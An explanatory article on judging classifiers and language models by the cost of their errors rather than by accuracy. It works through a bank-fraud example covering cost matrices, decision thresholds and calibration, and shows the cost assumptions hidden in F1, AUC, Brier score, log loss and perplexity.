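# Judging language models by the cost of their errors instead of their accuracy

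## Errors, costs and the best point at which to act

Cost-sensitive evaluation scores a model by what its mistakes cost, rather than by the more common method of counting them. The idea comes from statistical decision theory and applies to any system whose output leads to an action, which now includes language models. Hospitals, banks and websites use them to flag patients, hold payments and take down posts, and a chatbot has to either answer a question or decline it. In each of these jobs, a model can act when it shouldn't (a false positive, or false alarm) or fail to act when it should (a false negative, or miss). These two errors rarely cost the same, so the model that makes the fewest mistakes may not be the one whose mistakes cost the least.

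A bank might have a language model read 1,000 payments, 50 of them fraudulent, and block the frauds. Model A catches 20 frauds and blocks 5 good payments. Model B catches 45 frauds and blocks 80 good ones. Each missed fraud costs the bank $500, and each good payment blocked costs it $10 in staff time and lost goodwill.

| Policy | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Good payments blocked | Accuracy | F1 | Total cost |
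|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 5 | 96.5% | 0.533 | $15,050 |
| Model B | 45 | 5 | 80 | 91.5% | 0.514 | $3,300 |
| Block nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 | $25,000 |
| Block everything | 50 | 0 | 950 | 5.0% | 0.095 | $9,500 |

Together with the good payments that each model lets through (945 for A, 870 for B), these counts make up a confusion matrix, a table that sorts decisions by what the model did and what was true. The usual scores are calculated from these counts. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. Precision is the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent: 20 of 25 for A, or 80%, and 45 of 125 for B, or 36%. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of frauds that the model caught, 40% for A and 90% for B. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), an average that is closer to the lower of the two.

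Prevalence is the share of cases in which acting is right. Here it is 5%, so a bank that blocks nothing is 95% accurate. Provost and Fawcett give a more extreme example in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, where ordinary cases outnumber interesting ones 999 to 1 and classifying every case as ordinary is 99.9% accurate.

A cost matrix assigns a cost to each cell of the confusion matrix. In the example, a miss costs $500, a false alarm costs $10, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost is the sum of each count multiplied by its cost, divided by the number of cases. It is $15.05 per payment for A and $3.30 for B. Accuracy and F1 both rank A above B, but A's expected cost is more than four times B's, so ranking by expected cost reverses the order. This is called a ranking reversal. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that accuracy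 is itself an expected cost in which both errors cost the same.

None of this is new or difficult, but machine learning researchers seldom do it. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and find which metrics researchers used to score yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the three conferences, with a share above 50%.

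The last row of the table divides each model's expected cost by that of the best policy that ignores the input, as Ferrer recommends. A value above 1 means the model does worse than that policy, which here is to block every payment, at a cost of $9,500. B scores 0.35 and A scores 1.58, so the bank would save $5,550 by dropping model A and blocking everything. That result is absurd, and it suggests a problem with the assumed prices. A cost of $10 per customer may be right when 80 are annoyed and far too low when 950 are, because a bank that blocks every payment has no payments business.

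### Where the preference flips

The $500 cost of a missed fraud and the $10 cost of a false alarm are assumptions, so it helps to know how far they could change before A became the better choice. B misses 25 fewer frauds than A but wrongly blocks 75 more good payments, so the two cost the same when a missed fraud costs three times as much as a false alarm. B is cheaper whenever the cost ratio is above this break-even point of 3:1. The assumed ratio is 50:1, so the bank could overstate the relative cost of a missed fraud sixteenfold and still be right to pick B.

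The same subtraction can compare A and B with the two policies that need no model, blocking nothing and blocking everything. Blocking nothing has the lowest cost when the ratio is below 0.25, A when it is between 0.25 and 3, B when it is between 3 and 174, and blocking everything when it is above 174.

Published ratios for payments cover a surprisingly large part of that range. *SecureBank* (2025), a design for a banking security system, uses 50:1 and labels the figure an experimental assumption. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) gives the false alarm a weight of 13, because a wrongly refused customer takes away more future business than a single fraud costs. If a missed fraud counts as 1, that is a ratio of 1:13, at which the bank in the example should use neither model and block nothing. The two ratios differ by a factor of 650, although both are for the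 same industry. The disagreement is about how customers behave, so a confusion matrix can't settle it.

Break-even ratios also depend on prevalence. Provost and Fawcett work with rates instead of counts. A model's operating point is its hit rate paired with its false-alarm rate, the share of good cases on which it wrongly acts: 40% and 0.5% for A, 90% and 8.4% for B. Their condition for equal cost, rearranged, gives

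break-even ratio = (difference in false-alarm rates ÷ difference in hit rates) × (good cases per bad case).

For A and B, the break-even ratio is 0.079 ÷ 0.5 × 19, which is 3 again. If fraud falls from 5% of payments to 0.5% and both models keep their operating points, there are 199 good payments for every fraud, and the break-even ratio rises to about 31. B still wins at 50:1, but by less, costing about $1,090 per thousand payments compared with A's $1,550. Because fraud is rare, a bank may be tempted to test models on a sample enriched with fraud, but it will then overrate the model that flags more payments unless it uses the true fraud rate when calculating costs.

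If one model has both fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than another, its errors cost less in total, whatever the cost of each type of error. This is called dominance. For example, if B had wrongly blocked 4 good payments instead of 80, it would have beaten A on accuracy, F1 and total cost, regardless of the cost ratio. Checking for dominance takes a few seconds and can avoid a long debate about what a fraud costs. The ranking can reverse only when one model has more false negatives and the other has more false positives.

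A model that no other model dominates can still be a poor choice at every cost ratio. Suppose model C misses 25 frauds and wrongly blocks 30 good payments. Neither A nor B dominates it, since it misses fewer frauds than A and blocks fewer good payments than B. But C is cheaper than A only if a missed fraud costs more than 5 times as much as a blocked good payment, and cheaper than B only if it costs less than 2.5 times as much. Both can't be true, so C is never the best of the three. Provost and Fawcett give a geometric version of this test, in which each model is a point on a plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate. If a string is stretched over the top of the points, any model below it can be discarded.

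### The probability at which acting pays

So far the models' decisions have been fixed. Many models can also output the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and the bank then has to choose the probability at which to block it.

Let p be the probability that a given payment is fraudulent. Blocking it costs $10 if it turns out to be good, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × $10. Letting it through costs $500 if it turns out to be fraudulent, an expected p × $500. The two are equal when p = 10/510, just under 2%. Above that the bank should block. With C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for that of a false negative, the optimal threshold is

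p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same derivation to determine the one correct action for a language model that has stated a belief and knows the two costs. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. It is 50% when the costs are equal, 25% when the ratio is 3, and 1/51, or about 2%, when the ratio is 50, as it is for the bank. The bank should therefore block even payments that are 97% likely to be good. Among 34 such payments, about one is fraudulent, so blocking them all costs $330 in wrong blocks but prevents a $500 loss. Blocking every payment also beat blocking none because a payment about which the bank knows nothing has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, which is above the threshold.

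The standard reference for this rule in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). It covers the general case, in which right decisions may also have costs or benefits. C_FP is then the cost of acting on a good case minus the cost of holding back on it, and C_FN is the cost of holding back on a bad case minus the cost of acting on it. Both differences have to be positive. If one is not, the best policy is to give every case the same answer, and the model is unnecessary.

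Elkan also shows how easily people get a cost matrix wrong. A widely used German credit dataset came with costs of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. But refusing a loan moves no money, whoever the applicant is. The 1 is forgone profit, so it is measured from a different baseline than the 5. Two sets of four customers whose results should differ by 8 units differ by only 6 under this matrix. The mistake doesn't change the threshold, which depends on cost differences that stay the same, but the totals are no longer amounts of money. For the same reason, the $10 in the payment example must include the fee the bank would have earned on the good payment.

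Costs can also vary with the case. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a fraud is worth $20, refusing an honest customer costs $20, approving a fraud loses the whole amount, and approving an honest payment earns 2% of it. The probability of fraud above which it is better to refuse is about 15% for a $100 payment and under 4% for a $1,000 one. *FraudFox* (2026) uses the cost of an investigation and the cost of annoying an innocent customer to derive a similar rule for choosing between accepting a payment and investigating it. The boundary is a hyperbola in price and probability.

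A third choice is to pass the case to somebody else. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern recogniser that may refuse to classify, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version. If a human check costs $3 and settles the case, the bank should ask for one whenever blocking the payment and letting it through would each have an expected cost above $3. That happens when the probability of fraud is between 0.6% and 70%.

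A common way to make a model apply a 2% threshold was to leave its own cut-off at 50% and rebalance its training data. Elkan proves how much rebalancing this requires. For a threshold of 1/51, it means keeping one good payment in 50, which reduces 950 to 19. But Elkan advises against the method, arguing that rebalancing has little effect on the standard learning algorithms of the time. It is better to train on the original data and apply the threshold to the model's probabilities afterwards.

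That advice depends on the model's probabilities being calibrated. Of the payments to which it gives a 2% chance of fraud, about 2% should turn out to be fraudulent. If the true figure is 0.2%, blocking those payments costs the bank an average of $9.98 each to avert an expected loss of $1. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) shows that if a model's probabilities are calibrated, putting them straight into the cost formula gives the best decisions anyone could make from that model's output. Someone with access to the payments themselves might still do much better. For example, if 5% of all payments are fraudulent, a model that answers "5%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the bank can only use it to block every payment.

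### Why two models change places

A model can be more accurate than another but have higher error costs because it acts at the wrong point, cannot distinguish the relevant cases, or produces inaccurate probabilities. These problems have different remedies, and the totals in a cost table do not show which remedy is needed.

Signal-detection theory, a branch of psychophysics, separates an observer's sensitivity from its criterion, meaning its readiness to act. Both can be calculated from the operating point, which is the observer's hit rate and false-alarm rate. If z is the function that turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, sensitivity is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and the criterion is minus half the sum of the same two z values, so a positive criterion means reluctance to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to language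 models that must judge whether any action is warranted. On a test of when to call an outside tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.65 and 0.64. Yet one seldom calls the tool even when it should, while the other calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. Any difference in how much harm the two errors do would separate these models sharply, but their balanced accuracies don't show this.

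The same formulas give the bank's model A a sensitivity of 2.3 and model B one of 2.7. Their criteria are much further apart, at 1.4 and 0.05, so A's main problem is that its threshold for a positive answer is too high. If the scores behind both models follow the bell curves that the theory assumes, nearly all of the gap in cost comes from the thresholds, because resetting each model to its cheapest threshold lowers A's cost from $15,050 to roughly $3,650 and B's from $3,300 to about $2,720.

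A bank may not be able to set its blocking threshold precisely. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), language models that decide whether to block payments rate risk from 1 to 5, which leaves only two natural cutoffs for a bank that aims to block 5% of payments. If the bank blocks only payments rated 5, Claude Sonnet comes close to that target, Claude Opus blocks far less and GPT-5.4 blocks well over 5%. Comparing the three models at this cutoff would therefore mostly show how often each one assigns a 5.

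Discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, is harder to repair. Imagine a model D that recognises 25 of the 50 frauds with certainty but cannot distinguish the other 25 from the 950 good payments. It gives the first group a fraud probability of 100% and everything else 2.6%, and it is perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 50%, its accuracy is 97.5%, the highest of all the models, but its misses cost $12,500. Lowering the threshold below 2.6% only reduces the cost to $9,500, because it blocks all 1,000 payments. No threshold brings D's cost near B's $3,300, because D lacks information about the doubtful cases, which matter most at a cost ratio of 50.

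A miscalibrated model can make fewer errors than a calibrated one and still have a higher cost, even if it orders its cases well. Ferrer and Ramos show this with 100,000 simulated cases. They took a calibrated classifier and made one overconfident copy and one underconfident copy, without changing which answer either copy thought more likely, so all three had the same error rate. A fourth classifier, calibrated but working on harder data, made more errors than any of them, but it had a lower cost than both distorted copies when the two kinds of error had very unequal costs.

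Something similar happens with real models. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that return probabilities over fixed answers instead of text. One task was to assign support tickets a priority from 0 to 4, where ranking a ticket too low cost 2 per level and ranking it too high cost 1. When the models gave their most likely answers, the errors of a 9-billion-parameter model cost 4,780 per 10,000 tickets, and those of a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family cost 8,980. When each model chose the answer with the lowest expected cost by its own probabilities, the larger model's cost rose to 7,960 and the smaller one's fell to 5,000, so the smaller model now had the lower cost. With calibrated probabilities, this rule would have done worse than choosing the most likely answer only by chance.

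Their phishing test shows how the formula goes wrong at low thresholds. A missed attack cost as much as 20 false alarms, so the threshold was 1/21, or 4.8%. The strongest model, a commercial system named Jev, got 98.4% of the emails right on its most likely answer. But it was underconfident and gave nearly all legitimate mail a phishing probability above 4.8%. Following the formula, it flagged 498 of 500 emails, which raised the cost from 3,200 to 4,820 per 10,000 emails. This result is less secure than the ticket result, because Sharma and colleagues traced the loss on a larger sample to a single email template. The mechanism is still general, because at a threshold of 2% or 5%, small errors in the stated probabilities move many cases from one side of the threshold to the other.

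Probabilities that language models state in words are often much further off than that. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 mathematical problems and then had it try them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. It did tend to give higher estimates for the problems it resolved, so the estimates were informative for ranking the problems even though they were far too high overall. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on 200 four-choice questions by the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome. Five models did worse than they would have by picking answers at random and always stating 25%, although some of the five had reasonable accuracy.

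If a model ranks cases well, inaccurate probabilities are easy to correct for. Elkan noted that naive Bayes classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities that are too extreme, and proposed choosing the threshold by trial on data with known outcomes. *SecureBank* tries every score in a validation set as the threshold, picks the one with the lowest total cost, and fixes it before the final test. With a miss costing 50 times as much as a false alarm, the chosen threshold gave 13 misses and 34 false alarms, for a cost of 684. Flores and colleagues point to a theoretical result that choosing the best threshold in this way amounts to recalibrating the model. This method requires labelled cases from the bank's own traffic and a new search whenever the costs change.

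No such search would fix model D. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and Koyejo (2025) split the excess cost of a model's decisions into a part due to miscalibration and a part that remains after recalibration. The second part arises when a model gives the same probability to cases whose true risks differ. They estimate both parts from data, so a team can see whether further training is likely to earn back its cost before paying for it.

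## What accuracy, F1, AUC and perplexity assume about costs

Anyone who picks a model by its accuracy or F1 also assumes a cost for each kind of error, usually without knowing what that cost is. For most common metrics, it can be worked out. Comparing two of the bank's models shows how much the assumed costs differ between metrics. Model B blocks 125 payments. Model D gives half of the frauds a fraud probability of 100% and every other payment a probability of 2.6%. Suppose B also gives a probability of 36% to each payment it blocks and 0.57% to each of the other 875. B is then calibrated, as D already is.

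| Metric | Model B | Model D | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a 50% threshold | 95.0% | 97.5% | D |
| Highest F1 | 0.514 | 0.667 | D |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.54 | 0.70 | D |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0338 | 0.0244 | D |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.1125 | 0.1163 | B |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 | B |
| Lowest cost at a ratio of 50:1 | $3,300 | $9,500 | B |

The metrics disagree because each model is better at different cost ratios. If the bank always uses the cheapest threshold, D costs less when a missed fraud costs under 4 times as much as a false alarm, and B costs less when it costs between 4 and 174 times as much. Above 174 times, the cheapest choice with either model is to block everything, so they tie.

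### Accuracy, the Brier score and log loss

Only the ratio of the two costs affects which model is cheaper, so they can be scaled to add up to 1. Let a false positive cost c and a false negative 1 − c. The optimal threshold is then simply c, and the cost ratio is (1 − c)/c. The bank's ratio of 50:1 corresponds to c = 1/51, or about 0.02. If FP and FN are the shares of all cases that are false positives and false negatives, the expected cost is

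L(c) = c × FP + (1 − c) × FN.

At c = 1/2, L(c) is half the error rate, so accuracy equals 1 − 2L(1/2). Accuracy is therefore the right metric for a bank that minds missing a fraud exactly as much as blocking a legitimate payment. Flores and colleagues point out that choosing a model for criminal sentencing by its accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

Balanced accuracy uses a different cost ratio. Ferrer shows that it sets the cost of each error in inverse proportion to how common the true class is. The bank has 19 good payments for every fraud, so balanced accuracy counts a missed fraud as 19 times as costly as a false alarm. If fraud fell to 0.5% of payments, the ratio would rise to 199:1, although the bank would lose no more on each fraud than before.

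A team that doesn't know c can average the expected cost over all its possible values. Take a single payment to which the model gives a fraud probability of s. A bank that trusts the model blocks the payment when s is above c. If the payment is fraudulent, the bank misses it at every c above s and pays 1 − c each time. Adding up these costs gives

∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)²/2.

If the payment is good, the bank wrongly blocks it at every c below s, and the costs add up to

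∫₀ˢ c dc = s²/2.

Both results are half the squared gap that the Brier score averages over all payments, so the Brier score is twice the expected cost for a user equally likely to face any c between 0 and 1.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The same calculation produces log loss if each c has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). For a fraud, the factor 1 − c cancels, leaving the integral of 1/c from s to 1, which equals −ln s. For a good payment, the result is −ln(1 − s). *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* derives log loss, squared error and the plain error rate from a single family of assumptions about how uncertain the costs are.

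Papers differ on the factor of 2 in the Brier result. Flores and colleagues omit it from the theorem in their main text but include it in the last line of the proof in their appendix. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, include it by giving every c a weight of 2. The factor is needed when the two costs sum to 1, but it never changes which model scores better.

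The weights change the ranking. The Brier score spreads its weight evenly over c, but very unevenly over cost ratios. Half of its weight falls on ratios below 1:1, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Only 20% falls on ratios above 4:1, where B has the lower cost, and only 2% on ratios above 50:1. D therefore has the better Brier score. Log loss gives the same weight to every doubling of the ratio, so the step from 1:1 to 2:1 counts as much as the step from 64:1 to 128:1. B has the lower cost over more than five doublings, which gives it a slightly better log loss than D.

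Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological. Accuracy puts all its weight on one cost ratio, the Brier score spreads its weight evenly whatever the costs are, and log loss puts unlimited weight on extreme ratios, where one error does almost no harm and the user hardly needs a model. "Pathological" seems too harsh for the Brier score, since equal weights are reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the costs. But a bank usually knows at least which of its two errors is worse, and the Brier score doesn't use that information.

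The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. This makes them good for training and testing, because the forecaster has no incentive to exaggerate. But a rule can be proper without ranking imperfect models by their usefulness. B and D, for example, are both calibrated, but the two rules rank them in opposite orders.

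### F1 and the Matthews coefficient

F1 is harder to translate, because it isn't an average of costs. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of frauds caught. The good payments that the model correctly lets through appear nowhere in the formula. That can be convenient, for example when a program looks for names in a text and nobody can count all the places where it rightly found none. But the total cost of the errors doesn't require that count either, as long as correct decisions cost nothing.

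The threshold that maximises F1 generally implies a cost ratio other than 1:1, even though the formula gives the two errors equal weights. The denominator equals the number of frauds plus the number of blocked payments, so blocking one more payment with a fraud probability of s adds an expected 2s to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if s is more than half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that for calibrated probabilities the best threshold is exactly half the model's highest possible F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%.

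A threshold of F1/2 minimizes cost when the cost ratio is 2/F1 − 1. That ratio is 2:1 for model D, whose highest F1 is 0.667, and about 2.9:1 for model B, whose highest F1 is 0.514. A bank that tunes both models for F1 therefore acts as if a missed fraud became more expensive when it switched from D to B. The implied ratio rises as a model's best F1 falls, and reaches the bank's actual ratio of 50:1 only when the best F1 is about 0.04.

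The threshold also depends on which other cases are in the batch. Lipton and colleagues use the example of a case with a probability of 10%. If it is the most probable case in its batch, the rule that maximises F1 flags it. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 50%, the highest F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the rule does not flag the case. A bank using this rule would block or allow a payment depending on its other customers' payments.

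Lipton and colleagues also prove that if a model gives every case the same probability, flagging all of them maximises expected F1. That happens to be the cheapest policy for the bank at 50:1, but it would still maximise expected F1 if only one payment in a million were fraudulent. This can cause trouble when a system assigns many labels and its developers average the labels' F1 scores. They studied the tagging of medical articles with 26,853 subject terms. If a model has lost the features that identify a rare term, the thresholds that maximise this average make it apply the term frequently.

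Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, argues that researchers should replace F1 and the Matthews coefficient with expected cost. The argument also covers F-beta, which generalises F1 by weighting misses β² times as heavily as false alarms. In an earlier version of the paper, Ferrer rewrites 1 − F-beta as an expected cost divided by a quantity that grows with the share of cases the model flags. So if two models have the same expected cost, the one that flags more cases scores higher, whether or not the extra flags are correct. In one set of examples, each model makes 90 errors on 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. F1 is 0.69 if all the errors are false alarms, 0.55 if they are evenly split, and 0.18 if they are all misses.

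Someone who cares more about misses may like that ordering, but Ferrer argues that they should state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and put that number in the cost matrix. Among good models, F1 agrees fairly well with an expected cost in which a miss counts as two false alarms, so a team that likes F1's behavior can get something similar from a metric whose assumptions are explicit.

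The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between a model's decisions and the truth. If π is the prevalence and q is the share of cases that the model flags, Ferrer's formula for it can be written as

(hit rate − false-alarm rate) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))].

The first factor is a sensible measure of how well the decisions separate the two classes. The second grows as the decisions become more lopsided. On 1,000 cases divided equally between the classes, a model with 250 errors scores 0.50 if half of them are misses and 0.58 if they are all of one kind. At the bank, B has a much higher first factor than D, 0.82 against 0.50. But D blocks only 25 payments, which raises its second factor to 1.40, compared with 0.66 for B, so D scores higher overall.

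Tuning a model for F1 means relying on a single cost ratio, which is set by the model's own performance. People usually defend F1 by saying that nobody has agreed on the costs, but that is a good reason not to rely on a single ratio.

### AUC and the value of a ranking

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots a model's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good payment, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Model D scores half of the frauds above every good payment and the other half the same as every good payment, so its AUC is 0.75.

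AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model halved all its probabilities, its AUC would stay the same, but a bank with a 2% threshold would let through many payments it should block. AUC can also mislead when two models' curves cross, because the model with the larger area may be worse at every threshold anyone would use. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, notes that crossing is common and cites a comparison on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that dominated all the others.

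Hand's main objection is that AUC assumes different distributions of costs for models with different scores, although the cost of a missed fraud does not depend on which model the bank is testing. For any model, each value of c has a threshold that minimizes cost, so a probability distribution for c implies one for the thresholds. Hand shows that when the thresholds follow the distribution of the model's own scores, the average of the lowest achievable costs is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC), in the notation used above. Hand compares using AUC this way to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

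AUC can evaluate two models at very different cost ratios, as the bank's models show. For a calibrated model, the cheapest threshold is c, so AUC weights each value of c by how often the model assigns that probability. Model B gives 87.5% of payments a fraud probability of 0.57% and the rest 36%, so its AUC reflects its cost at a ratio of 174:1, with a weight of 87.5%, and at about 1.8:1, with a weight of 12.5%. Model D gives 97.5% of payments a probability of 2.6% and the rest 100%, so its AUC reflects its cost at 38:1, with a weight of 97.5%, and at a ratio of zero, where missing a fraud costs nothing, with a weight of 2.5%. At 50:1, B happens to be better, as the AUCs suggest, but neither AUC measures performance at that ratio.

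Hand proposes replacing AUC with the H measure, which makes comparisons consistent by applying one fixed distribution of c to every model. The default distribution, 6c(1 − c), peaks at equal costs and puts only about 0.1% of its weight on cost ratios above 50:1, so it suits a fraud team even less than the Brier score does. Hand recommends that researchers who have views about the costs use their own distribution and also report the result under the default.

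Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. They assume instead that every c is equally likely and that the user sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, whatever the costs are. The expected cost is again a linear function of AUC, but now the distribution of c is the same for every model. Because the thresholds are random, even a perfect ranking has an expected cost above zero. If the two classes have equal weight and the costs are scaled to add up to 2 to match the error rate, the expected cost is 0.25 for a perfect ranking and 0.75 for the worst possible one. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, extend the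 method to other metrics, including accuracy and the Brier score, by changing how the user chooses the threshold.

In their reply, Flach and colleagues show that AUC can be a consistent measure of cost, but only for an unusual user who ignores costs when setting the threshold. They are right that people often set thresholds badly, and that the best threshold on old data may not be the best on new data. But a bank that knows a missed fraud is expensive will at least try to set a low threshold. Neither side disputes that AUC is a sound measure of ranking.

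Ranking is all that matters when a team can act on only a fixed number of cases. Suppose the bank's investigators can check K payments a day, P payments are fraudulent, and TP of the checked ones turn out to be frauds. There are then K − TP false positives and P − TP false negatives, and Flores and colleagues show that the total cost is

c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP.

K, P and c are the same for every model, so the model that finds the most frauds has the lowest cost, and we can identify it without knowing the cost ratio. The right metric is precision at K, the share of the K highest-ranked cases that are positive. Recall at K ranks the models the same way.

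Even here, the model with the higher AUC can be the wrong choice. If the investigators can check 25 payments, D finds 25 frauds and B finds 9 on average. If they can check 125, B finds 45 and D about 28. The two models find the same number of frauds at about 73 checks. B has the higher AUC whatever the capacity, because AUC averages over all possible capacities. Hand shows that if the share of the population accepted for investigation is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the average hit rate rises linearly with AUC. So AUC suits a team that needs a ranking but has no idea how many cases it can handle. A team with time for about 50 checks should compare the models at 50.

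### Why calibration error matches no set of costs

The threshold formula relies on calibrated probabilities, which may be a reason to choose the model with the smallest calibration error. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by stated probability. It then takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual frequency of the outcome, and averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

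Schneider and colleagues call a metric decision-aligned if, under some fixed weighting of decision problems, it always ranks predictions in the same order as their average cost, including ties. For yes-or-no decisions, accuracy, the Brier score and log loss meet this definition with the weightings described above. Expected calibration error fails it under every weighting.

The proof relies on the fact that when each payment is a separate decision, the total cost is a sum over payments. Whether changing one prediction lowers that total can't depend on the predictions for other payments, but whether it lowers calibration error can. In a test with one fraudulent payment and one good one, a model that gives each a 50% chance of fraud has a calibration error of zero, because half of the payments in that bin are fraudulent. If the model raises the probability for the fraudulent payment to 90%,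 its calibration error rises to 0.3. If it had given the good payment 0%, the same change would have cut the error from 0.25 to 0.05. Raising the probability for a fraudulent payment can never increase the cost of the bank's decisions, so no set of costs could produce the increase to 0.3.

Calibration error fails as a way to rank models, but a team can still use it to find out what is wrong with a model. Ferrer and Ramos recommend calibration metrics only for such diagnosis during development, and they use proper scoring rules to measure the quality of the probabilities.

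Schneider and colleagues also applied their test to tasks that involve choosing a fixed number of cases. All seven metrics they examined failed, including accuracy, the Brier score and log loss. These metrics depend on predictions for the whole dataset, even though the benefit depends only on which cases rank high enough to be chosen.

One experiment ranked forecasting models for a wind farm by various metrics and by how much the models would have earned in electricity bids, then measured agreement between the rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. The median was −0.16 for log loss, −0.24 for expected calibration error and 0.09 for mean squared error. Metrics designed for the study around the costs of decisions did better, but reached only 0.16, and the range of results for every metric included zero. The experiment is stronger evidence that the usual metrics are poor guides to profit than that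 the new ones are good guides.

### Which metrics researchers use

Flores and colleagues surveyed papers from the 2024 meetings of ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, the text of each paper and a list of metrics to look for, and told it to support its findings with quotations. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reread the papers that Haiku had identified as using yes-or-no classifiers, and the researchers checked a handful themselves.

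Among the papers with such classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUC. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML. The researchers found the counts for accuracy and AUC reliable, but whether a paper used precision and recall as metrics or only mentioned them was sometimes a judgement call.

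Flores and colleagues judge whether these choices are appropriate by asking whether each case is a separate decision and whether the user knows the threshold in advance. Their recommendations follow, with expected cost in place of net benefit, which is a rescaled version of expected cost common in medicine.

| | Each case is a separate decision | Only a fixed number of cases can be acted on |
|---|---|---|
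| Threshold or number known | Expected cost (accuracy if both errors cost the same) | Precision or recall at K |
| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier score or log loss | AUC, or the area under the precision-recall curve |

They argue that most real uses belong in the lower left cell, with separate decisions and uncertain costs, and that most papers use metrics from the other three. They have less evidence for the first claim than for the second. Their analysis using Sonnet suggested that nearly all the papers dealt with separate decisions, but they left this result out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning from the model. A paper may also have good reasons to report accuracy, such as comparison with earlier work. Still, it is unlikely that both errors cost the same in more than half of the applications at a machine learning conference.

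### Perplexity

The metrics so far apply to decisions with a few possible answers. Developers of language models also need to test how well a model predicts ordinary text, and their standard metric is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To compute perplexity, a tester takes an existing text, finds the log loss on each token that actually occurs, averages over the N tokens and takes the exponential:

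perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N].

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 8 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is computed from the average log loss per token, so each token counts the same, whatever depends on it. Suppose a medical report has 200 tokens, and one word, "malignant" or "benign", determines the treatment. An old model gives the correct word a probability of 0.90. A new model's log loss is lower by 0.01 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) on each of the other 199 tokens, which is the gain from raising a token's probability from 0.500 to 0.505. These gains add up to 1.99 nats. The old model's log loss on the decisive word is 0.105 nats, so the new model's can rise to 2.095 nats, a probability of about 0.12, before its perplexity is worse.

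The two models therefore have the same perplexity, although the old one gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 90% and the new one gives it 12%. If the new model gives most of the remaining 88% to the opposite word and always writes the most likely word, it will get the diagnosis wrong. Smaller gains on the other tokens can hide such a failure when the text is longer. In a report of 2,000 tokens, a gain of 0.001 nats per token is enough.

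Perplexity also doesn't depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong words. Suppose the correct word is "malignant" and two models both give it a probability of 0.90, but one assigns the remaining 0.10 to "cancerous" and the other assigns it to "benign". Their log loss on that word is identical, even though writing "benign" would change the patient's treatment and writing "cancerous" would change only the wording.

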